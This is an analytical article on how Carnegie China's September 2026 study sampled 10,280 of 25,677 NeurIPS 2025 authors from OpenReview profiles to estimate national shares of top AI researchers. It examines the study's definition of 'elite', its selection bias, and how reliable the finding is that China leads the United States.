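# How Carnegie China's September 2026 study sampled and counted top AI researchers

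## What the study is and what it reported

In 2025, 40.6% of a large sample of leading artificial intelligence researchers worked in China and 34.2% in the United States. In 2022 the United States had led, by 46.4% to 27.1%. The figures come from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 23 September 2026. The study's headline figures are rounded to whole percentages; the decimals appear in The Information's news brief *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Ma directs Carnegie China, an Endowment research centre with an office in Singapore (NCUSCR, *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition*, 2026).

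All the researchers in the sample wrote papers for the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a yearly machine learning meeting. Ma and Yang treat having a paper accepted there as the mark of a top researcher.

By subtraction, China's share rose 13.5 percentage points and the American share fell 12.2, while the rest of the world's share fell only from 26.5% to 25.2%, so nearly all of the shift was from the United States to China. But NeurIPS submissions also rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025, with little change in the acceptance rate, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). A third of the later conference is probably more people than nearly half of the earlier one, so the number of NeurIPS authors in the United States could have risen even though the American share fell.

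Ma and Yang call their edition "v3.0" because it continues the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the think tank MacroPolo launched in 2020 and updated once before closing in 2025. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* notes that Ma had been MacroPolo's managing director, so the series kept its most visible spokesman when it changed publisher. Ma and Yang write that they kept the earlier method and that the main difference is scale. AI tools let them process more than 10,000 authors, whereas the previous edition used a much smaller random sample. They also stayed with a single conference partly so that their results could be compared with earlier years. They print the 2022 figures beside their own, which lets them report that China has overtaken the United States rather than only rank countries for one year.

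Ma and Yang count researchers because they think elite researchers drive progress in AI models. American and Chinese companies compete most visibly over these models, so in Ma and Yang's view that competition is largely over talent. Talent is also practical to study because it can be counted.

### How publishing at a machine learning conference works

The big yearly machine learning conferences review full papers, much as journals do, and publish the ones they accept, whereas in many sciences conferences are for talks and publication happens in journals. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call these conferences primary venues for new AI research. Part of the reason is speed. Chen and colleagues say the life cycle of AI research is often under seven months, so short that even a yearly conference regularly presents work that newer results have overtaken. Doctoral students' careers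 are also a reason, because they are under heavy pressure to publish at the top few venues.

NeurIPS began in 1987. Its 2025 conference, held in San Diego and Mexico City, had about 26,000 registrants, according to the NeurIPS fact sheet. Ma and Yang's population consists of people who wrote or co-wrote an accepted paper, whether or not they registered.

To get a paper accepted, its authors first upload it to OpenReview, the web platform that NeurIPS's *Supporting Our Community's Infrastructure* calls the "backbone of peer review" for the conference. Several other researchers then read and score it. *Rejoinder* (2026), a paper on the statistics of peer review, gives three to five scores as typical for conferences of this kind. The authors may answer the criticism in a written rebuttal. An area chair, who handles a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and the rebuttal, and senior area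 chairs and the programme chairs re-examine disputed cases.

Reviewers' scores alone don't decide which papers are accepted. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes area chairs who argued for papers that reviewers disagreed about, often successfully, and others who got highly rated papers rejected by pointing out flaws the reviewers had missed. That year, 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs took part, and the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers (24.52%).

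Ma and Yang count 5,823 accepted papers, 533 more than the main track accepted. The difference presumably comes from the conference's two smaller tracks. One is for position papers, and NeurIPS (2025) reports that it accepted 40. The other is for datasets and for the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, and is the subject of NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

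Acceptance at NeurIPS depends a good deal on luck. Arbuzov and colleagues recount that in 2014 and again in 2021, the conference had two independent committees review the same set of papers, and both times the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. This matters less for a count of countries than for any one author, because bad luck with reviewers should fall about equally on authors everywhere. But it still affects each country's share. The more chance there is in the selection, the more the accepted authors resemble a cross-section of everyone who submitted, and the more a country's share can rise simply because its researchers submit more papers.

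Some important research never goes through peer review. *Rejoinder* names OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek as laboratories that release much of their research as reports without waiting for it. A count based on NeurIPS papers includes their staff only through the papers they submit to the conference.

### From a conference programme to a national share

Ma and Yang get from the list of accepted papers to "41% China" in five steps. They start with the 25,677 people who wrote the 2025 papers, then take a sample of those with a full career history, from first degree to current employer. *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (The News International, 2026) reports that this sample has 10,280 people. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) adds that the histories come from OpenReview, where researchers enter their own, and that people checked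 the output of the AI coding tools.

Third, the study codes each researcher's career as a few countries. It records the country of the first degree as the researcher's origin, regardless of citizenship, and the country of the current university or company as the workplace. The calculation is then mostly a matter of dividing the number of researchers working in China by the total number in the sample. Finally, the study compares the results with those from 2022.

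A researcher with a first degree from Peking University, a doctorate from an American university and a job at Google in California counts as Chinese by origin and adds one to the American workplace total. If the same person moves to a company in Beijing before the next edition, the American total falls by one, the Chinese total rises by one, and China's retention rate (the share of researchers of Chinese origin who work in China) goes up slightly.

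The final step compares two years, so the earlier steps have to work the same way in both. If complete career histories are found for a different mix of people in one year than in the other, the shares can change even if nobody changes jobs. Press reports tend to omit the sample. The News International, for instance, wrote that China "employed 41% of the world's leading AI researchers", but the 41% is a share of the NeurIPS authors whose careers Ma and Yang could trace.

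### Origins, migration and institutions

| | 2022 baseline | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Work in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Took a first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |
| Highest-ranked institution | Google | Peking University |

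China's lead over the United States is larger when researchers are counted by where they took their first degree than by where they work. In 2025, 57% of the sample had taken a first degree in China and 13% in the United States. Migration narrows the gap. Within the sample, Ma and Yang counted a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Movement between the two countries is still lopsided, though less so than in 2022. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) contrasted the ratio of 30 to 1 with China's two-year effort to attract foreign scientists through a new visa and generous grants.

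A larger share of China's graduates stay home than before, and the share of researchers working in the United States who have a Chinese first degree also rose, by four percentage points. These findings are consistent because the retention rate is a percentage of the researchers who took a first degree in China, while the American figure is a percentage of those who work in the United States. The pool of Chinese-origin authors grew so fast that a smaller fraction of it can still fill a larger share of American posts. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reported a rise in "the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States", which could mean a share of either group.

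South Korea keeps 77% of its graduates, second to the United States (89%) and ahead of China (69%) and Europe (60%). Its science university KAIST climbed twelve places to third in the ranking of institutions. Stan is surely right to read this as a ranking of workplaces, since Google came first in 2022 and awards no degrees, though Ma and Yang describe it as a ranking of who produces talent. The National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University both entered the top twenty. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped off the list, although Europe as a whole became a slightly more attractive place to work. India's share of top talent fell by two points.

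### Why more Chinese researchers stay home

Ma and Yang think China's retention rate probably rose from 57% to 69% for two reasons. Chinese graduates now find jobs more easily in a booming domestic AI industry, and tighter American visa rules make it harder for them to leave, especially for graduate students in science and engineering. Ma told reporters that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI now offer pay "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to start the company.

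Both explanations are plausible, but the count doesn't test either one. It includes researchers' degrees and employers, but not their job offers, visa refusals or what they wanted to do.

One difficulty with the visa explanation is that the restriction Ma and Yang link to dates from June 2020, two years before their baseline. It could still have caused a change after 2022, because a student it kept out of an American doctoral programme in 2020 might well be publishing from China by 2025. Checking for such a delay would mean splitting the sample by year of graduation. Newer measures came too late to explain the change. The $103,265 fee Stan mentions on new H-1B visas (the main American visa for skilled workers) was still only a proposal in September 2026, and China's latest exit restrictions began that month.

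The retention rate can also rise without anyone making a different choice about where to work. Suppose that of 100 Chinese-origin authors in the first year, 57 work in China and 43 abroad. If 39 more researchers who studied in China and never left then start publishing at NeurIPS, the rate rises from 57% to 69% (96 out of 139), even though the same 43 are still abroad. NeurIPS has grown so fast that some of the measured increase may well have happened this way.

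Retention accounts for only part of China's gain. Multiplying the Chinese-origin share by the retention rate gives the share of the sample that both studied and works in China, which was about 26% in 2022 and 39% in 2025. This group includes nearly everyone in the sample who works in China. If only the origin share or only the retention rate had risen, the 2025 figure would have been about 32%. (These figures are calculated from the rounded shares.) So roughly half of the gain comes from the growing proportion of NeurIPS authors who took a first degree in China, which a theory of why graduates stay home does not directly explain.

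Another, separate question is whether Chinese researchers who had already settled in the United States are now leaving. Answering it requires following the same people over time. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) addressed it for the Carnegie Endowment in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, nine months before Ma and Yang published, and reported "enduring American strength in AI, built on Chinese talent".

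## Who counts as a top AI researcher

Ma and Yang's study counts everyone who wrote or co-wrote at least one of the 5,823 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 as a top AI researcher, a total of 25,677 people. Citations, seniority and how much an author contributed to a paper make no difference. A doctoral student who was sixth author on one paper counts the same as a professor with ten, and someone who had papers at the conference in 2023 and 2024 but none in 2025 doesn't count. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, is on NeurIPS's list of invited speakers for 2025, but invited speakers count only if they also have an accepted paper.

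Many of the 25,677 researchers are near the start of their careers. *Scholarly Data Taxonomy Management* (2026), a paper about matching submissions with suitable reviewers, uses test data from 5,286 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers. Only 11,235 of those papers' authors had at least five earlier publications, a number equal to 44% of Ma and Yang's total. Accepted papers missing from that dataset would add some more, but roughly half of the study's top researchers seem to have had fewer than five earlier publications. Ma and Yang's description of NeurIPS authors as the "Navy Seals" of AI doesn't fit such a junior group well, although doctoral students do much of the research in machine learning and some of them will lead the field in ten years.

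Ma and Yang give three reasons for using a single conference. It allows like-for-like comparisons over time. NeurIPS in particular captures the people most likely to take the technology to new frontiers. And the new edition extends existing data, which they say makes it the only continuous study of elite AI talent over the last six years. The first and third reasons are nearly the same, and would apply equally well to any conference MacroPolo had started with. Only the claim about frontiers can justify the word "elite", and Ma and Yang mostly assert it. To support it, they describe what NeurIPS authors work on, which includes making models more capable, cheaper to run, smaller and easier to adapt.

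### Which papers are in the 5,823

*Scholarly Data Taxonomy Management* covers 5,286 NeurIPS 2025 papers, and *nips statistics*, a table on the conference-results website Paper Copilot, covers 5,275. Both numbers are close to the main track's 5,290, so the two smaller tracks almost certainly account for the rest of Ma and Yang's total.

The organisers of the datasets and benchmarks track never gave the number of papers they accepted, but it can be estimated by subtraction. Taking the main track's 5,290 papers and the position track's 40 from the total of 5,823 leaves 493. NeurIPS reports 1,995 submissions to the datasets track, so 493 acceptances would be a rate of 24.7%. That is close to the track's 25.3% rate the year before, and its chairs were trying to match the main track's standards. The remaining 493 papers are therefore very likely the ones the datasets track accepted.

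Including these papers is reasonable. NeurIPS (2025) said in its call for papers that accepted datasets papers would appear in the same proceedings as the others. The datasets track's chairs did notice that scores were higher and closer together than in the main track, partly because a dataset is less often "technically incorrect" than a new method. NeurIPS was much more selective with the 40 position papers, which argue for a view and don't have to report new results, accepting about 8% of the 496 it considered.

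None of this can have much effect on the national shares, because the two smaller tracks supply only 9% of the papers. If they also supply about 9% of the authors, China's share among those authors would have to differ from its share in the main track by 11 percentage points to change its overall share by one point.

### Where "top 20%" came from

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker* (2020) described authors at NeurIPS 2019 as approximately the top 20% of AI research talent, just after noting that the conference had accepted 21.6% of submitted papers. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) kept the label "top ~20%" for NeurIPS 2022, although the acceptance rate had risen to 25.6%. In 2025, the main track accepted 24.5% of submissions, and all three tracks together accepted about 24.2%. By MacroPolo's reasoning, the authors Ma and Yang studied would be roughly the top quarter.

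| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers reported by the tracker | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Accepted papers, main track only | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,290 |
| Main-track submissions | 6,614 | 10,411 | 21,575 |
| Main-track acceptance rate | 21.6% | 25.6% | 24.5% |
| Description of the authors | "top ~20%" | "top ~20%" | "elite" |

The reasoning doesn't work, though, because an acceptance rate is a fraction of papers and the label is about people. Someone who submits three papers, each with a one-in-four chance, has a 58% chance of getting at least one accepted (if the decisions are independent). One accepted paper also qualifies all its authors for the label. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that the average number of authors on an accepted paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, partly because researchers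 now give authorship for more kinds of contribution.

By a rough estimate from MacroPolo's own figures, about a third of the researchers who submitted papers in 2019 had one accepted, rather than the fifth that the label implied. That year, 15,920 researchers submitted papers and 1,428 papers were accepted. A fifth of the researchers would be about 3,200 people, or 2.2 authors per accepted paper. But MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) gives at least 3,824 authors for the previous year's conference, and *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), a comparison of AI conferences, lists 1,013 papers for it, which makes about 3.8 authors per paper. At that ratio, the 1,428 papers would have had some 5,400 authors.

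Even a correct percentage would only rank people against others who submitted to NeurIPS that year. Most of the world's AI researchers and engineers didn't, so the top third of submitters could be a much smaller share of the whole field. The percentage also depends on who else submits. If ten thousand more weak papers had arrived in 2025 and reviewers had rejected them all, the acceptance rate would have dropped to about 17% and the same authors would have seemed more elite.

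Calling accepted authors "top" researchers also assumes that reviewers pick the best papers. Good evidence on this comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another big yearly machine learning conference, which publishes its reviewers' scores. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) used those scores to estimate how much reviewers of the same paper disagree, and then simulated the conference. In the simulation for 2025, 35% of the accepted papers were not among the best 32% of submissions, where the best papers are those that would score highest over many independent reviews.

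That simulation uses only the first round of scores, before authors reply and reviewers discuss the papers, so the real decisions could be better. But when two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, discussion only raised the correlation between their average scores from 0.575 to 0.586.

Ma and Yang were right to present their results using the vaguer term "elite" instead of the percentage, which is wrong.

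### What growth does to the word "elite"

NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and, by Ma and Yang's count, 5,823 in 2025, about four times as many. Some of the increase came from adding a datasets track in 2021 and a position track in 2025, but the main track alone grew 3.7-fold. Between 2022 and 2025 the main track almost exactly doubled, whereas comparing MacroPolo's count of 2,671 with Ma and Yang's 5,823 suggests growth of 118%.

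The authors are about as elite as before if "elite" means a fixed fraction of the people trying to get in, because the main track's acceptance rate in 2025 was between the rates for 2019 and 2022. If it means something like the few thousand people most likely to produce the next big advance, the group has become much broader, unless the number of such people also quadrupled in six years. The Navy SEALs comparison suggests the second meaning, because special forces don't usually double in size every three years and stay as selective.

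There may be many more excellent researchers than before, because AI has attracted a great deal of talent and money since 2019. But ICLR review scores suggest that quality hasn't fully kept up with the number of papers. Between the 2023 and 2025 conferences, the number of reviewed papers grew 2.4 times, while the number with an average score of at least 6, just above the acceptance threshold, grew by only half. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether more of the newer submissions were middling or reviewers had become more reluctant to give high scores. The share of low scores stayed about the same, which is slight evidence that reviewers didn't become harsher overall.

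Growth also affects reviewing. NeurIPS's programme chairs wrote that they had to recruit more area chairs from self-nominated candidates, many of whom had never done the job at NeurIPS. They also wrote that reviewers sometimes lacked the expertise for newer topics.

A broader group doesn't bias a comparison between countries if it has broadened at the same pace in each of them. But suppose most of the newcomers are from Chinese universities while the researchers at the very top are still mostly in the United States. China's share of all NeurIPS authors would then rise quickly, while its share of the top researchers would barely change. Looking at a narrower group is the obvious way to check whether this has happened.

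### The "top 2%"

At NeurIPS, most authors present their work on a poster, and the organisers choose a small number of accepted papers for a talk, called an oral. For the 2018 conference, MacroPolo looked up all 113 researchers with oral papers, whom it called the top 1%, and compared them with the researchers who wrote the other accepted papers.

About a quarter of the larger group were Chinese-born, and MacroPolo estimated that a third of those worked at Chinese institutions. Only 10 of the 113 oral authors were Chinese-born, and all 10 were at American institutions or about to join one. MacroPolo classified employers by the location of their headquarters, so it would have counted someone at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working for an American institution. Even so, the larger group alone would have given a much more favourable impression of China's position.

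By 2022 the narrow tier had become the "top ~2%", and MacroPolo reported that the United States was "far and away the leading destination" for it. The tier probably again consisted of researchers with oral papers, since the fact sheet from NeurIPS (2022) lists 184 main-track orals, or 1.8% of the 10,411 submissions.

Neither the headline figures nor the six key takeaways of Ma and Yang's edition include a more selective top tier. 2025 is the first year in which China leads in the broad group, so it would be useful to know whether it also leads at the top.

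Someone could still do the count for 2025, but it wouldn't match the one for 2022 because orals have become much rarer. Paper Copilot lists 77 in the main track for 2025, or 0.4% of submissions. Adding the 683 "spotlights", a middle category of papers that the organisers singled out, brings the share to 3.5%, so neither the orals alone nor the two categories together make up a top 2%. The 77 orals probably have only a few hundred authors, few enough to look up by hand, as MacroPolo did for 2018.

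The conference's prizes give a small hint of what such a count might find. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers from Qwen (the AI model team of the Chinese company Alibaba), Princeton and the University of Washington led three of the best papers of 2025. Chinese institutions, nearly absent from the top in the 2018 data, are evidently now present there, but three papers are too few to estimate a national share.

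### Researchers who publish elsewhere, or not at all

Ma and Yang's definition leaves out people who published at other conferences, such as ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), but not at NeurIPS. ICLR alone accepted roughly 3,700 papers in 2025, based on the acceptance rate and number of reviewed papers given by Arbuzov and colleagues. This is probably the least serious of the gaps, because the three conferences cover similar subjects and a group that does well at one is likely to submit to the others. MacroPolo admitted in 2019 that a single conference was "necessarily incomplete" as a measure of a country's talent and said it intended to add measures based on citations, other conferences and machine learning contests, but the series still relied on NeurIPS alone in 2026.

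Engineers are a bigger omission. Training a large model takes people who keep thousands of chips running together, prepare the data and make the finished system fast enough to sell, and much of that work never becomes a conference paper. It isn't clear which country the count understates more as a result. In 虎嗅网's *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026), an essay published two months before Ma and Yang's study, the economist Xi Chunying warned against using NeurIPS figures to measure national strength in AI. But Xi also named China's huge number of engineers as one of its main advantages, so a count that included engineers might well put China further ahead.

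For the comparison with the United States, the most important objection is that some companies keep their research to themselves. When MacroPolo began counting NeurIPS authors, it argued that talent was easy to quantify because leading AI research was "relatively open source". That was fair in 2019, but it is less true now that several leading companies bypass peer review for much of their work. Research that a company never releases is even harder to measure. A researcher at one of these companies may be among the best in the world and have no reason to spend months getting a paper through NeurIPS.

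Some evidence suggests that the people at these companies are a different mix from NeurIPS authors. Ma cited some of this evidence in a November 2026 *Washington Post* article, which 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) summarises in Chinese. *The Economist* found that 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, and that 51% of NeurIPS authors in 2025 had started out in China.

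Part of that gap is unsurprising, because GPT-5's contributors worked for one American company and NeurIPS authors work all over the world. OpenAI is not typical of every American laboratory either. According to a leaked list that Ma mentions, half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence team came from China. NeurIPS authors are therefore a poor guide to who works at any one of these laboratories.

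Ma and Yang answer objections of this kind with their first reason for using one conference, which is that a fixed venue makes the years comparable. If NeurIPS has always missed the same sort of people to the same extent, the shares may be wrong in every year while the change between years is still about right. This argument is weaker if the bias has grown. If American companies published less in 2025 than in 2022, some of the American decline is a decline in publishing rather than in talent.

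China's lead in the sample was 6.4 percentage points (40.6% against 34.2%). If the same shares held across all 25,677 authors, about 10,400 would be in China and 8,800 in the United States, a difference of roughly 1,600. The United States would draw level if its companies employed 1,600 more unpublished researchers of the same standard than China's did, which is plausible given how many people now work in American AI laboratories.

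Secrecy at a few companies could plausibly account for China's lead, but not for most of its gains since 2022. The United States then had 1.7 top researchers for every one in China. Restoring that ratio in 2025 would require about 9,000 unpublished researchers in the United States with no counterparts in China, more than the number of US-based authors at the entire conference.

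## From 25,677 authors to a sample of 10,280

Ma and Yang's sample leaves out 15,397 (60%) of the 25,677 people who wrote NeurIPS 2025 papers, apparently because their career histories had gaps. Whether China's lead also holds for NeurIPS authors in general depends on who was left out, which depends mostly on how researchers fill in an online form.

### What researchers enter on OpenReview

The list of authors is easy to compile because their names are on the papers. Under NeurIPS's 2025 rules, authors could add or remove names only until the abstract deadline. After that they could only change the order, so nobody could join a paper once they learned it had been accepted.

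The career histories are harder to establish. According to Stan, they come from OpenReview, where NeurIPS required every co-author to create or update a profile before the full-paper deadline. Ma and Yang should therefore have been able to find some record for nearly everyone on the list. But the conference wanted the profiles only to keep people from reviewing their colleagues' papers. If an author lists Stanford, for example, the system hides that author's submissions from reviewers who also list it.

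In its conflict-of-interest policy, NeurIPS asked authors to make the public "Education & Career History" section of their OpenReview profiles accurate for at least the last three years. The conference ignored anything earlier when checking for conflicts. Under the policy, authors who made false declarations to influence the choice of reviewers could have their papers rejected without review. Recent affiliations on OpenReview are therefore probably quite accurate, but NeurIPS gave authors no reason to enter a bachelor's degree from 2009.

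OpenReview asks for even less. Its guide *Entering Institutional Data* requires at least one position, with a start date and the institution's name, web domain and country. The guide's example of a complete profile lists one past position, as a doctoral student, and one current position. Ma and Yang would have excluded this person from their sample because the profile lists no bachelor's degree.

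The three-year rule covers a smaller share of a person's history the longer they have been out of college. Someone who finished a bachelor's degree in 2023 and went straight into a doctoral programme should have listed both, which would give a full history. Someone who started a doctorate in 2020 and was still working on it needed to list only that, and a professor who had been at the same university since 2005 needed to list only that position. So beyond the first few years after college, people provide a full history either voluntarily or because another conference asked for one.

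Some conferences, including CVPR (the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, a large yearly meeting on AI that interprets images), told authors to enter all their previous and current positions. Profiles carry over from one conference to the next, so researchers who had also submitted a paper to CVPR are more likely to have a full history than, for example, theorists who publish mainly at NeurIPS.

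Profiles can also be out of date. A position counts as current if its end date is blank, so a doctoral student who graduates and joins a company without updating their OpenReview profile still appears to be at the university. The requirement to update profiles before submitting should have kept this problem small, at least for moves before the deadline.

### Processing the profiles

Ma and Yang matched each author to a profile, identified the person's first degree, graduate degree and current job, and dropped anyone missing any of the three. AI coding tools helped them do this, and people checked the results.

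Sorting the entries takes some judgement because the same degree or university may appear in several forms. OpenReview has menus of positions and institutions, but people who can't find theirs can type in their own.

Shared names are another possible source of error. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists Li Shen first among authors, with 25 papers, and Kun Zhang and Haoxuan Li with 14 each. These names are common enough that some of the totals may combine several people's work. OpenReview avoids this by giving every profile its own identifier. ECCV, the European Conference on Computer Vision, shows its authors the example "~Yoshitomo_Matsubara1", in which the final number separates people with the same name. Shared names would have caused few errors if Ma and Yang followed the links from each paper to its authors' profiles, but searching by name could have attached the wrong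 history to some authors. This would have happened most often with Chinese authors, because many different Chinese names are spelled the same way in the Latin alphabet.

Neither Ma and Yang's findings nor the press reports about them include an error rate, a rule for matching authors to profiles, or a policy for handling authors who share a name.

A moderate rate of random mistakes wouldn't change which country is ahead. If the software had confused China and the United States for one in twenty of the researchers working in each country, China's lead would shrink from 6.4 percentage points to 5.8.

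Mistakes that remove people from the sample could do more harm. A program that failed to recognise "B.Eng." as a first degree, for example, would drop everyone who wrote it that way, and the abbreviation is more common in some countries than in others. Stan mentions only checks on the results. Someone checking the finished records would notice a wrong university, but would have to look through the profiles the program had rejected to notice a missing author.

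### Random draw or everyone with a full history?

The 10,280 are probably all the authors, out of 25,677, whose undergraduate and graduate careers could both be identified. The best evidence is Herald Economy's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a report from the South Korean news agency Yonhap, which describes the sample this way. Ma and Yang's wording is consistent with this, since they call the previous edition's sample "random" and their own only "much larger".

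The sample of 10,280 is only nine people larger than an exact 40% of 25,677, which would be 10,271. If the sample was every author with a full history, it came this close to a round percentage by coincidence. Ma and Yang may instead have aimed for 40% and stopped processing profiles once they had it.

Even if Ma and Yang chose at random among the complete profiles, the sample would not be a random sample of NeurIPS authors, because authors without a full history had no chance of being included. It would represent only authors with complete profiles.

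### Why the sample's size says little about its accuracy

If Ma and Yang had drawn 10,280 authors at random from the full list, only luck could have made the sample differ from the population, and statisticians can calculate how large such differences usually are. In the sample, 4,174 people worked in China and 3,514 in the United States, according to Herald Economy. That is a lead of 660 people, or 6.4 percentage points. For a simple random sample, the standard error of the difference between two shares p₁ and p₂ is

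√((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

where n is the number of people in the sample. With shares of 0.406 and 0.342 and n = 10,280, this comes to 0.0085, or 0.85 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.7 points, so the lead among all authors would very likely be between 4.8 and 8.1 points. The margin is even smaller, about 1.3 points, if the calculation allows for the fact that the sample covers 40% of the whole population.

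By the same formula, a random sample of about 700 authors would have been enough to show that China was ahead. The extra 9,500 people are useful for studying smaller countries. Singapore has 271 researchers in the sample, but would have had only about 18 in a sample of 700, too few for a meaningful comparison.

This margin doesn't cover selection error, which arises when the people in a sample differ systematically from the people outside it. Selection error doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If researchers in China are more likely than researchers in the United States to list their full education, processing more profiles in the same way makes the estimate more precise but no less biased.

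Without any assumption about the 15,397 missing authors, the sample only places China's share of all authors between 16%, if none of the missing authors worked in China, and 76%, if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but the sample alone can't rule them out.

China leads by 660 in the sample, so for the United States to lead among all 25,677 authors, it would need a lead of more than 660, or about 4.3 percentage points, among the 15,397 outside the sample. If a quarter of those 15,397 work in other countries, as in the sample, the two countries would tie overall with 39.5% of them in the United States and 35.2% in China. That American share is about five points higher than in the sample, and the Chinese share is about five points lower.

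The table gives the same calculation in terms of how many authors in each country have a full history. All the figures are calculated from the published counts, assuming that 40% of authors in the rest of the world have full histories, the same as the average.

| Share with a full history, China | Share with a full history, US | All authors in China | All authors in the US | China's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
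| 37.2% | 44.0% | 11,216 | 7,986 | 12.6 points |
| 40.0% | 40.0% | 10,426 | 8,777 | 6.4 points |
| 43.5% | 36.6% | 9,601 | 9,601 | 0 |
| 46.0% | 34.7% | 9,074 | 10,129 | −4.1 points |

The study's published lead is correct for all NeurIPS authors only if authors in China and the United States are equally likely to have a full history. The order reverses if authors in China are over 19% more likely to have one (43.5% against 36.6%). That isn't a big difference in how often people fill in an optional part of a form.

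### Who is likely to be missing

Senior researchers are the most obvious group with incomplete histories. NeurIPS's three-year rule doesn't cover their degrees, and many have had no reason for years to add anything to their profiles except a new job. If authors in China are younger on average, which seems likely given how quickly their numbers have grown, more of them will have full histories and the sample will overstate China's share.

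People who work at companies may also be missing more often, and there is some evidence of this for Google. Paper Copilot ranks Google third among affiliations at NeurIPS 2025, with 550, behind Tsinghua and Peking University. KAIST, MIT and Stanford are outside the top eight, so each has at most 439. But in Ma and Yang's ranking of workplaces, as Herald Economy reports it, Google is seventh and all three universities are ahead of it. This could be because Google's researchers tend to list their employer and little else. Alternatively, they may write more papers each, or Ma and Yang may have assigned people with two affiliations to their university.

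Losing company researchers would probably lower the United States' count more than China's, although Chinese companies also publish at NeurIPS. Google alone couldn't reverse the order, because 550 is less than 660 and some of its researchers are already in the sample. All the American companies together might, unless the missing employees of Chinese companies offset them.

According to Herald Economy, a full history also includes graduate study. The sample would therefore leave out undergraduates who have co-written a paper and engineers who went to work straight after a bachelor's degree, even if they filled in their profiles carefully. It's hard to guess which country loses more people this way.

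The computer vision conferences probably bias the sample towards China. Chinese universities are especially strong in that field, so a larger share of their NeurIPS authors will have entered every position for CVPR. Visa policy could have a similar effect. According to The News International, the United States restricts visas for graduates of Chinese universities with links to the military. A researcher in California with a degree from one of them might leave the degree off a public page and so drop out of the American total, though there can't be many such cases.

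Most of these guesses suggest that the sample overstates China's share, but none of them comes with a number. Some authors in China may also have rushed through the OpenReview form.

### A rough check on workplaces

Paper Copilot also has totals by country, which appear to depend only on authors' affiliations, so they can include people who never listed a degree. The totals are 12,046 for China and 9,058 for the United States, which makes China's 33% higher. In Ma and Yang's sample, China's total is 19% higher.

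The page doesn't give the unit, but it is probably authorships, so someone with three papers counts three times. The eight largest countries alone add up to 26,167, more than Ma and Yang's total number of authors, even though Paper Copilot covers about 300 fewer papers. Its 5,526 papers include 251 that NeurIPS rejected, but these can't account for China's lead. Even if each had six authors, all in China, removing them would leave China with about 10,500.

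Dividing the number of people in the sample by Paper Copilot's totals gives a rough idea of how well the sample covers each country.

| Workplace | People in Ma and Yang's sample | Paper Copilot's total | People in the sample per 100 in Paper Copilot's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 487 | 1,120 | 43 |
| United States | 3,514 | 9,058 | 39 |
| Singapore | 271 | 777 | 35 |
| China | 4,174 | 12,046 | 35 |
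| United Kingdom | 312 | 1,044 | 30 |

The sample seems to cover the United States slightly better than China, contrary to the guesses about missing authors. But the last column also depends on how many papers each person wrote. China's ratio would be lower if its authors wrote more papers each, even if they were just as likely to have full histories.

The United States could have had as many authors as China only if authors in China averaged a third more papers each than authors in the United States. That's possible, since a few professors in China put their names on a great many papers, but it would be surprising, because most authors are students and junior researchers who probably had only one paper at the conference.

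The table also suggests that coverage varies a lot between countries. South Korea's ratio is 45% higher than the United Kingdom's, and differences in productivity would have to be very large to explain all of that. So a 19% difference in how often people have full histories would not be unusual, and it would be enough to reverse the order of China and the United States. But there doesn't seem to be such a difference between those two countries in the direction that would help the United States.

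Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed all the papers accepted to NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025, and also found that China had overtaken every other region as the largest contributor. China therefore probably had more NeurIPS authors than the United States in 2025. The size of its lead is much less certain than a margin of 1.7 points would suggest, and the lead could well be larger than 6.4 points.

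Ma and Yang could measure how much the filter changed the workplace figures by comparing the shares for all 25,677 authors with the shares for the 10,280. Counting workplaces doesn't require education data, and OpenReview profiles have a field for each institution's country, so the current workplace should be available for nearly everyone except independent researchers and a few people with faulty profiles. The study's headline figures and key takeaways don't include this comparison.

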